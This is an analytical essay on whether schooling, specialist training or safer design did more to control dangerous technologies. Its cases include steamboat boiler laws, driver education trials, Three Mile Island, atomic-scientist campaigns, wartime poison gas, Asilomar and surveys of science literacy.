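The three economists used British patents to identify the industries that stood to gain most from the new technology. Japan's trade shifted towards those industries only after it had as much technical literature in its own language as Germany had in 1870. Around the world, the same shift appeared in places with access to technical writing but not in others. Japan made other reforms in the same decades, so the timing does not prove that the technical literature caused the shift. But most of those reforms would not obviously favour the industries with the most to learn from British patents.

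The translations probably reached few people directly. Their readers were engineers, managers and teachers, since mill girls did not need technical books. But a clever village boy no longer had to master English before he could become an engineer, so primary schools could supply more engineers than before. With schooling but no technical books in his language, he might have become a clerk. Here, as Wells argued, mass schooling and specialist skill worked together.

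### Which education mattered, and for what

The evidence that specialist skill helped people invent new machines is much stronger than the evidence that mass schooling did. Britain's schools were unremarkable when its mechanics were making Arkwright's and Watt's ideas work, and no researcher has shown that a more literate England would have done it sooner. There is a stronger case that mass schooling helped people adopt machines that others had invented, especially outside textiles and late in the nineteenth century. But researchers dispute the evidence from Prussia, and evidence from France and Japan suggests that general schooling helped most when pupils could go on to gain technical knowledge.

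A nation can adopt a technology without controlling it. The Prussian study measured a county's success by how many people worked in factories, regardless of what happened to them there. In Japan's cotton mills, young women worked shifts of eleven or twelve hours, often at night. Parliament passed a factory law only in 1911, the law took effect in 1916, and mills could still employ women at night until 1929. By then, primary school attendance had been nearly universal in Japan for two decades.

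Control over the gains also depended on where people worked, as well as on their training. Kelly and colleagues found that English farm labourers' pay rose by 80 to 90 per cent between the 1760s and the 1830s in industrialising counties, but by only 15 to 25 per cent in agricultural ones. Prices rose by about 50 per cent, so labourers near the mills became roughly a fifth to a quarter better off, while those in the farming south became roughly a fifth worse off. On this account, Engels' pause is largely the result of averaging two regions where real wages moved in opposite directions. The northern labourers had no more mechanical training than the southern ones, but they gained because nearby industry was competing for workers.

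The skill that built the steam engine also did not quickly make it safe. By the 1770s, British craftsmen could make a cylinder and piston fit closely, but they riveted boilers together from small iron plates, and the joints leaked so badly that operators kept adding oatmeal or dung to seal them. Britain had the best mechanics in Europe, yet boilers remained a weak and sometimes lethal part of its steam engines until the middle of the nineteenth century.

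## Whether training or safer design reduced accidents

People can make a boiler safer by teaching its attendant to keep the water high and the pressure low, or by building it so that a careless attendant does less harm. The second approach requires skill only from the designer. Steamboats, cars and nuclear power stations show how much each approach has added to operating control.

### Why safety experts rank training low

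Experts on accidents at work mostly prefer to change the machine. They rank safety measures in a list called the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US government's institute for workplace safety research, gives five levels in order of general effectiveness. A factory that cleans metal parts in a toxic solvent could apply them like this:

1. Elimination: stop cleaning the parts, if the next step works without it.
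2. Substitution: clean them with soap and water.
3. Engineering controls: enclose the tank and extract the fumes.
4. Administrative controls: train the workers, put up warning signs and limit the time anyone spends near the tank.
5. Personal protective equipment: hand out respirators.

Training is on the fourth level because it works only if people do what they learned. San José State University groups it with warning signs and standard procedures for this reason. An older NIOSH page, also called *Hierarchy of Controls*, explains that engineering controls rank higher because they remove the hazard at its source.

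A made-up example shows how much the choice between training and safer design can matter. Suppose 100 workers each feed a cutting machine 125,000 times a year, and put a hand under the blade once in every million feeds. That causes 12 or 13 injuries a year. A very good course that halves these slips still leaves about six injuries a year. A guard that stops the blade, but fails on one slip in a thousand, leaves about one injury every 80 years.

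*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) tested the ranking against 100 studies. It found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, while laws and regulation helped, but less. According to a summary by the Campbell Collaboration, which published the review, measures aimed only at individual workers were less effective than those aimed at a group or a whole organisation. Only 16 of the 100 studies were randomised trials, though, so some of the apparent benefit of engineering controls may come from other precautions taken by firms that pay for machine guards.

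The hierarchy is most useful to an employer who already knows what the hazard is and how to remove it. In the 1830s, hardly anyone knew why boilers on American riverboats exploded.

### Exploding steamboats

Steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries used high-pressure boilers. Some of the engineers who tended them had apprenticed for only three months. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes what followed and tries to measure what made the boats safer.

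Congress asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which disproved a popular theory that boilers blew up because the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

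In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that year. The law required an inspection every six months but did not say what inspectors should look for. Boat owners paid inspectors five dollars a visit, their only income from the job, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

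The act of 1852 was much stricter. It set up a government-funded federal inspection service. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and test it at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats had to carry a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and boilermakers had to use iron stamped according to its quality. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots.

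The table gives average yearly rates, calculated from Langlois and colleagues' figures. A person-mile is one mile travelled by one passenger or crew member.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–34 | 33 | 332 |
| 1835–39 | 21 | 252 |
| 1840–44 | 10 | 72 |
| 1845–49 | 9 | 82 |
| 1850–52 | 8 | 119 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

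The explosion rate had already fallen by more than four-fifths before the act of 1852. It then fell by 72 per cent in a single year. Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 act but a clear one from the 1852 act. By projecting the earlier trend forward, they estimated that without the new law there would have been about 22 explosions in 1853 instead of 5, and about 10 in 1860 instead of 6. The gap narrowed, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that owners would have made anyway. But the projection rests on only 27 years of data.

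Much of the earlier improvement came from better machinery. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main engine. When the boat stopped, the pumps stopped too, but the fires kept burning, so the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated. In the years before 1852 many owners fitted a separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", which could feed the boilers while the boat stood still, whether or not the engineer understood steam.

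Nobody can tell from these figures whether licensing engineers or inspecting boilers did more to reduce accidents after 1852, because both began under the same act, at the same time, on the same boats. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the pressure tests, but their calculation only compares the years before the act with the years after it. The old inspection rules stayed in force for boats that carried no passengers, so a historian could compare those boats with passenger boats, but this would still only measure the combined effect of the act's measures. In Britain, private associations inspected factory boilers from the 1850s without licensing the people who tended them, but the owners who paid for this were probably careful to begin with.

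Licensing also differs from training because it can make a trade safer by keeping out the worst engineers, even if nobody learns anything new. It did not prevent the worst disaster on the rivers. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, an inspected boat with a licensed engineer, exploded near Memphis soon after a hasty boiler repair, killing more than 1,100 people.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding and publishing research than by regulating. This would support the claim about education, but their evidence is thin. The Franklin Institute's findings reached many more people in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report that summarised them at length. Yet the explosion rate had halved around 1840, when few engineers had seen the findings, and fell only slightly in the three years after 1849.

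Some engineers did not want to learn from books. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the explosion of the *Knoxville* at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850. Earlier that day, a boy had come aboard selling a pamphlet on explosions, and the boat's engineer had told him that he knew his business and had no use for such books.

Cadwallader Evans, who wrote the pamphlet, also sold an automatic safety guard, which used a metal alloy that melted when the boiler grew too hot. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats to protect against incompetent engineers. The engineers called it a "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. They may have been right, because the guard apparently did not work well. By the early 1860s they had got rid of it.

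### Teaching teenagers to drive

American high schools taught driving to about 200,000 pupils in 1947 and about 1.3 million in 1967, a rare case of schools teaching much of a generation to control a dangerous machine. A 1964 review listed 30 studies, which suggested that pupils who took a course had fewer crashes. But most of those pupils had chosen to take it, and teenagers who volunteer for driving lessons may already be careful.

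The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid more than $4 million for a better test of driver education in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) describes the test in detail. Researchers listed more than 1,700 things drivers do, asked safety experts which mattered most, and built a course around those. The course took over 70 hours, with lessons in the classroom, on a simulator, on a closed track and on the road, some at night. The project recruited instructors from around the country.

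The researchers then randomly assigned 16,338 pupils to three groups of about 5,450. One group took the full course. The second took a short course of about 20 hours, including one hour on the road, that taught little more than how to pass the driving test. The third had no formal lessons. All the pupils had said they wanted a licence as soon as possible.

The courses did not reduce crashes. Over the next two to four years, 27.5 per cent of the pupils offered either course crashed at least once, compared with 26.7 per cent of those offered none. The short course did at least as well as the long one. Adrian Lund, Allan Williams and Paul Zador re-analysed the data in 1986 and found that pupils assigned to the full course had a significantly higher risk of crashing, because they got their licences sooner and so had more time as licensed drivers.

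Pupils who took a course had fewer crashes per licensed driver in the first six months. Supporters of driver education still cite this comparison, but it is misleading because a course can also change who gets a licence. If a course persuades a girl who only wants to drive to church on Sundays to get a licence, she adds one licence and hardly any crashes, so the rate falls even though nobody drives any better. Something like this may have happened in DeKalb County, where licensed drivers in the untrained group reported driving more than those in the trained group.

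*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a Cochrane Collaboration review, looked for every randomised trial that compared driver education in schools with none. It found three, with 17,965 students. Nine-tenths of the students were in the DeKalb trial, so the review is not much stronger evidence than that trial alone. In the Australian trial, 42 per cent of students in each group crashed. In the New Zealand trial, 16 per cent of trained students and 14.5 per cent of untrained students crashed, a difference that could be due to chance.

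The New Zealand trial shows most clearly that a course can increase the number of teenagers who drive. Boys who took the course got their licences after 111 days on average, compared with 300 days for boys who did not. For girls the figures were 105 and 415 days. Williams and colleagues describe the reverse effect in Louisiana, which in 1993 began to require a long and expensive course for anyone who wanted a licence at fifteen. About a third fewer fifteen-year-olds got licences, and crashes per fifteen-year-old fell by 11 to 20 per cent, although crashes per licensed fifteen-year-old rose.

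These trials do not show that driving skill is useless, because the pupils without a course also learned to drive, presumably in most cases from a parent or friend. The trials therefore compared professional lessons with informal ones, and the professional lessons added little or nothing to safety. The trials took place before mobile phones and modern licensing rules.

Recent studies are more favourable. Ohio requires new drivers under 18 to have 24 hours of classes, 8 hours behind the wheel with an instructor and 50 hours of supervised practice, but those who wait until 18 can skip all of it. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 120,000 new drivers there. It found that drivers licensed at 16 had 27 per cent fewer crashes in their first two months than those licensed at 18, and 19 per cent fewer in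 their first year. These figures allow for neighbourhood income, driving test results and time with a learner's permit.

Ohio's younger drivers also face limits on night driving and passengers, which may explain part of the difference. Eighteen-year-olds may also be unusual. People licensed between 21 and 24, most of whom also had no training, crashed about as rarely in their first year as the trained 16-year-olds. A supporter of training could reply that training had made 16-year-olds as safe as adults.

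Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety*, found that trained drivers in Ohio had about 70 per cent lower odds of a severe crash in their first year than untrained drivers. They compared 72,024 trained drivers with 1,825 untrained ones, but judging by the published estimates, the untrained group had only about eight severe crashes. They acknowledge that safety-conscious teenagers may have been more likely to choose training, and that they could not separate the effect of training from that of the driving restrictions.

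A new randomised trial, described in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025), may settle some of this. The researchers plan to assign 999 learners in Pennsylvania to six hours with an instructor, two hours of online hazard training or a course that teaches no driving skills. They expect to finish in December 2027. The trial is too small to detect a modest change in crashes, so they will mainly count how often the new drivers brake hard. A course could reduce hard braking without saving many lives, but a clear reduction would still be the best evidence for training in decades.

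### Belts, steering columns and later licences

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for cars. From 1968 new cars had to have seat belts, and steering columns that collapsed in a crash instead of spearing the driver. Like steamboats, cars had been getting safer before the law. Langlois and colleagues report that American road deaths fell from about 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s to 5.5 in 1967. But progress had slowed, with the rate falling by only 8 per cent between 1957 and 1967. It fell by 39 per cent over the next ten years, though the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, introduced in 1974, may account for part of that.

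Researchers can measure the effect of a seat belt more directly than that of a law. They compare how often belted and unbelted people died when they were sitting side by side in the front of the same car in the same crash. NHTSA estimates that belts reduce the risk of death by 45 per cent for people in the front seats of cars. Charles Kahane, who worked at the agency, estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) that belts and other vehicle safety features saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through belts.

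The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people would drive more dangerously in safer cars, cancelling much of the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this idea in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They compared American states over time and found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove worse. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government claimed.

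A seat belt works only if someone fastens it, so belt use is a good test of public understanding. In the early 1970s Leon Robertson and colleagues used a cable television system to show messages in favour of seat belts to one group of homes in a town but not to another. After nine months, observers on the road found that drivers from the two groups wore belts equally often. In the early 1980s about one American in seven wore a belt. The first state law requiring people to wear them took effect in New York at the end of 1984, other states followed, and by 2020 about nine in ten people in front seats wore one. Information alone had achieved very little, though knowing what belts were for probably made the laws easier for people to accept.

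Governments have also limited when beginners may drive. Under graduated licensing, beginners first practise with an experienced driver, then drive alone but not late at night or with a car full of friends, and later get a full licence. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combines five studies of such schemes and finds 19 per cent fewer crashes, though it rates the evidence as low quality.

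Research on skidding allows a fairly close comparison of training with design. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, offered a free 90-minute course to about half of nearly 3,000 young drivers, chosen at random. Only 234, or 16 per cent, took it, and the group offered the course crashed as often as the group that was not. Farmer had found in 2010 that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide, cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about half. It works for every driver of the car, whether or not they have taken a course.

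| Measure | Estimated effect | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver education in DeKalb County | 3 per cent more pupils crashed (between 2 per cent fewer and 9 per cent more) | Randomised trial |
| Offer of skid training | 1 per cent more crashes (between 24 per cent fewer and 34 per cent more) | Randomised trial |
| Graduated licensing | 19 per cent fewer crashes | Two trials and three before-and-after studies |
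| Seat belt | 45 per cent lower risk of death in the front seat | Comparison of people in the same crashes |
| Electronic stability control | 49 per cent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes | Comparison of similar cars with and without it |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because they measure different outcomes. A seat belt, for example, does not prevent a crash. Training was also tested most strictly, while the estimates for seat belts and stability control come from weaker kinds of study. Still, the estimated effects of belts and stability control are so large that only a serious flaw in those studies would reverse the order.

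A short driving course may not do much to prevent crashes. Even seventy hours, which is long for a sixteen-year-old's course, would be very short for pilot training. NHTSA points out that teenagers crash because they take risks and lack experience, as well as because they don't know the rules.

### Three Mile Island

Nuclear power provides the best case for training. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel stayed hot. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators cut the flow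 because an instrument seemed to show that the system had too much water. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It called their training greatly deficient because the training had prepared them for normal operation but not for serious accidents. The simulator they had practised on could not reproduce what they saw that morning, when pressure fell while the water level seemed to rise. The operators held federal licences, so the licensing examination had not picked up the gap.

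The commissioners also blamed confusing procedures, a badly designed control room, and companies that did not share what they knew. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there made the same mistake at low power, without serious harm. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned that it could happen again and urged his colleagues to send operators clear instructions. They still had not done so when the accident happened thirteen months after his warning.

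By the end of 1979, American power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It accredits training programmes and inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. The federal regulator began to require realistic simulators in the 1980s, and operators now typically spend one week in every five or six in training. Most of their work is watching automatic systems that rarely fail, so only a simulator gives them regular practice with emergencies.

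Safety then improved a great deal. The regulator counted 2.38 significant events per reactor in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has melted down in the more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island, which happened after roughly 400. If the risk had stayed at one meltdown in 400 reactor-years, the chance of getting through the next 4,000 without another would be less than one in 10,000. But one accident is a poor guide to the earlier risk. If the risk had been one in 4,000 all along, the clean record since then would be unremarkable, with a chance a bit better than one in three.

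Better training was only one of the changes after 1979. Engineers fitted instruments that showed whether the relief valve had actually closed, and others that warned when the cooling water was close to boiling. Companies rewrote their emergency procedures, and the regulator tightened its rules. Some plants also moved into competitive electricity markets, which gave their owners more reason to avoid breakdowns because they lost money when a reactor stopped. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at these plants did not get worse, and on some measures it improved.

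So the safety figures, like the steamboat figures, cannot separate the effect of training from other possible causes. The case for training rests more on what happened in the control room. Investigators identified the operators' mistake, traced it to something they had learned or failed to learn, and showed that a different response would have saved the core. The evidence on steamboat engineers is less specific, because they usually died before anyone could learn what they had done wrong.

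Unlike teenage drivers, nuclear operators are chosen by an employer, train for a year or more before they get a licence, and keep taking tests for as long as they work there. Those who fail can lose their jobs. The companies also have a strong motive to check on one another, since an accident at one station could close them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, that this shared danger made the industry's self-regulation work. But self-regulation sometimes needed the government's help. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect.

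Training cannot make up for a design flaw that operators have not been told about. On 26 April 1986, the crew at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine broke several rules during a test and left their reactor unstable. They then pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the control rods. Because of the rods' design, this briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core, and the reactor exploded. Some engineers had known about this effect since 1983, but the operators were unaware of it. International experts at first blamed mainly the crew, but in 1992 they shifted much of the blame to the design. Engineers have since modified the rods and fuel in other reactors of this type, so safety no longer depends on operators knowing about the flaw.

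The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in a plant where many parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that nobody has imagined and so nobody can train for. He wanted to abandon nuclear power, a step that counts as elimination in the hierarchy of controls. The American record since then counts against his more pessimistic expectations but not against his argument, since such accidents could be rare.

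Skilled people can also see a danger and not act on it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside. Engineers had known for years that the acid could corrode steel, and staff had seen deposits of it on the lid. The regulator had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the company persuaded it to wait until February.

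## Whether educated publics govern dangerous technologies better

The owners of Davis-Besse and the federal regulator agreed on how long the reactor could run before its inspection. People who lived nearby had no say, and few of them could have judged whether acid was eating through the lid. Political control of a dangerous technology is often difficult because most of the people entitled to decide about it do not understand it. If education solves this problem, societies whose citizens or experts know more should make better decisions about weapons, chemicals and the climate.

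### How much a citizen has to know

The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought this remedy would fail. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that people act on simplified pictures of a world too large for them to see, and he wanted expert bureaus to supply officials with facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he added that nobody, himself included, could be competent to judge every public question. He thought schools could not change this, because new problems appear faster than teachers can understand them and explain them to children. In his view, voters could at most judge by outward signs, such as whether one side refuses an open inquiry, and support whichever insiders seemed to behave better.

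The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis. But in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he warned that experts left to themselves become a class with interests of its own. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches," he wrote, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that citizens had to be able to judge what research meant for their common life, even if they could not do the research themselves, and he thought they could learn this through better reporting and local discussion.

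Writers now call this the Dewey–Lippmann debate, though the two men disagreed less than the name suggests. Neither thought mass schooling was enough, but they differed over public understanding. Lippmann's view implies that campaigns to teach the public about a technology should change little, while Dewey's implies that ordinary people who hear the evidence and discuss it should reach sensible decisions without technical training.

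### The atomic scientists' campaign

Scientists who had built the atomic bomb began a campaign to educate the public about atomic energy within weeks of Hiroshima. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving military officers to run the atomic energy programme and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it, and these joined to form the Federation of American Scientists. The scientists also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, spoke to clubs and churches, and published *One World or None* (1946), a book of essays that sold about 100,000 copies. The physicist Edward Condon gave senators lessons in nuclear physics.

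The scientists' campaign achieved its main domestic goal. The May–Johnson bill failed, and in August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the programme under a five-member civilian commission. The scientists were not the only cause, since Truman's advisers also disliked the May–Johnson bill because it gave the president too little power over the commission it proposed. But the scientists raised the alarm early, when Congress might have passed the bill after a single day of hearings.

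Civilian control gave the public little say. The same act made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret by default, so citizens could learn little about the programme. Truman's advisers argued mostly in secret about the hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful than the atomic bomb, before he decided in January 1950 to go ahead with it.

The scientists also wanted international control. They told Americans that the secret would not last, because other countries could build a bomb within a few years. Polls in 1945 found that a large majority wanted to keep the secret anyway. In March 1946 a government committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Its members thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating.

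Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were worked out. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

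Some historians blame Baruch's additions for the plan's failure, and others think Joseph Stalin would have rejected any version, since he had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. Either way, the campaign could have persuaded every American voter and still failed, because the plan also needed the agreement of Stalin, whom voters could not remove. More generally, public understanding can change what a democracy does but not what its rivals do.

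### What kept most countries from building the bomb

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. A lack of skill does not explain the difference, since Germany, Japan and Sweden have all had the scientists and engineers to build a bomb. Specialist education made nuclear weapons harder to control, because it gave more countries the ability to build them.

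Treaties and inspections helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors verify that the bombs were gone. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Alliances also helped limit the spread. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to stop work that could have led to a bomb.

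Public understanding helped in two cases. Swedish officials considered building a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, and public opinion turned against it after a long debate, though Sweden also had reason to expect American help in a war. The second case is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. An American test in 1954 had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and the chemist Linus Pauling later collected the signatures of more than 11,000 scientists against testing. In St Louis, volunteers collected children's milk teeth, and researchers found that the radioactive strontium in them had risen with the tests. Parents could object to that without understanding fission. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments, however, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States carried out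 most of its tests after signing it.

Deterrence, the fear of being bombed in return, probably helps explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But it would not have prevented a war that began by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. He later told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, his education may have mattered a great deal, though he was on duty by chance.

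### German chemistry and poison gas

Before 1914 Germany led the world in chemistry. Germans had won five of the first thirteen Nobel prizes in the subject, and German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. Its schools were also strong, and fewer than one army recruit in a hundred was illiterate. If mass schooling and specialist skill brought restraint, Germany should have been among the last countries to misuse chemistry.

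On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French trenches. The dye industry already produced chlorine in bulk. The chemist Fritz Haber organised the attack. He later won a Nobel prize for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and several other future Nobel laureates served in his gas unit. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War.

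Germany had signed an international declaration in 1899 against shells that spread poisonous gas, but its officials argued that this did not cover gas released from cylinders. In October 1914, 93 prominent Germans, among them Haber and five other past or future winners of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war, including its invasion of Belgium. The manifesto is a good example of the delusions that Wells partly blamed on education.

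German voters had no chance to stop the gas, because the army answered to the Kaiser and not to parliament. But Britain and France had elected governments, and both were using lethal gas within a year. The case therefore counts against mass schooling and specialist skill as safeguards, but only weakly against public understanding, because no government asked its citizens whether to use gas.

Fear of retaliation seems to explain the later pattern of gas use better than the 1925 treaty that banned gas in war, and much better than schooling. Italy had accepted the ban but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, where the Ethiopians could not reply in kind. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large stocks of gas and hardly used them on the battlefield, although German chemists had by then discovered nerve agents far deadlier than chlorine.

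### Biologists hold back

Molecular biologists have a better record. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different species to make recombinant DNA, and some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

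In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that riskier experiments should have stricter precautions. For some experiments they required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, a safeguard that does not depend on technicians being careful. In 1976 the US government turned their advice into rules for the research it funded.

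This is the best evidence that specialist skill can lead to political control, since the biologists saw a possible danger before anyone was hurt and gave up some work to avoid it. But the conditions were unusually easy. Few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants, and the pause lasted only months. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union, which had recently joined a treaty banning such weapons, was secretly setting up a huge programme to make them, and its scientists soon applied the new genetics there. The dangers discussed at Asilomar turned out to be smaller than many had feared, so the rules were never severely tested.

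The public had almost no part in the meeting, but it had a larger one the following year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a new laboratory for such experiments. The city council stopped the riskier work and appointed a board of local people, which included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor but nobody who worked in the field. After hearing evidence from both sides for months, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the government required, and the council agreed.

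This is very close to what Dewey had in mind. The board members could judge what the experiments meant for the city even though they could not have done the experiments themselves. Lippmann could answer that by the end they were no longer ordinary citizens, because they had spent months on one question, which most voters will never do for any technology.

### What surveys of scientific knowledge find

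The broadest evidence on public understanding comes from surveys that compare what people know about science with what they think of it. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries to test whether people distrust science because they know too little about it. After allowing for age, sex and education, they found that people who knew more were slightly more favourable towards science. Someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge, or ahead of about five people in six, was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable.

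The link between general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole was stronger, at 0.14. It was about zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. However, people who knew more about biology tended to view modified food more favourably. Differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the results.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with a survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. It found an effect of 0.16 and a positive link in every country except Morocco. But its measure of knowledge was crude, because it used only three questions, one of which just asked whether people had ever heard of a vaccine.

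None of this shows that knowledgeable people govern technology better. People who view science favourably can still judge a particular technology poorly, and a public that liked every new invention would have very little control over any of them. People may also learn about science because they already like it.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, studied how people judge a risk that their government has to decide about, which is closer to political control. In January 2010 they surveyed 1,540 American adults online, asking eight questions on basic science and fourteen on numeracy. Respondents also rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10.

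Some of the answers were what Lippmann would have expected. Fewer than half of the sample knew that the Earth takes a year to go round the Sun. Another question was about 100 women tested for breast cancer. Ten had cancer, and the test detected nine of them, but nine of the healthy women also tested positive. A woman with a positive result therefore had a 50 per cent chance of having cancer. Three per cent of the sample answered correctly.

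People who scored well worried very slightly less about the climate, when they should have worried more if ignorance were the reason people worried too little. Values mattered far more than scores. Kahan and colleagues asked people how much they favoured equality over hierarchy, and how far they wanted government to protect people or leave them alone. Those in the more hierarchical half of the sample on the first scale and the more individualist half on the second rated the climate risk at 3.15 on average, compared with 7.4 for those in the opposite half on both.

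Knowledge widened this gap slightly. The table shows average ratings calculated from the published estimates, for people one standard deviation from the average on both value scales and on knowledge.

| Risk and outlook | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, egalitarian and communitarian | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Climate change, hierarchical and individualist | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear power, egalitarian and communitarian | 7.7 | 6.5 |
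| Nuclear power, hierarchical and individualist | 6.2 | 4.0 |

On climate change, the gap is less than five points among people who know little and more than five and a half among those who know a lot. This widening is small, though readers often remember it as the main result. Values accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, and the widening accounted for about one per cent more. On nuclear power, people with more knowledge worried less whatever their values, but the difference was larger among hierarchical individualists.

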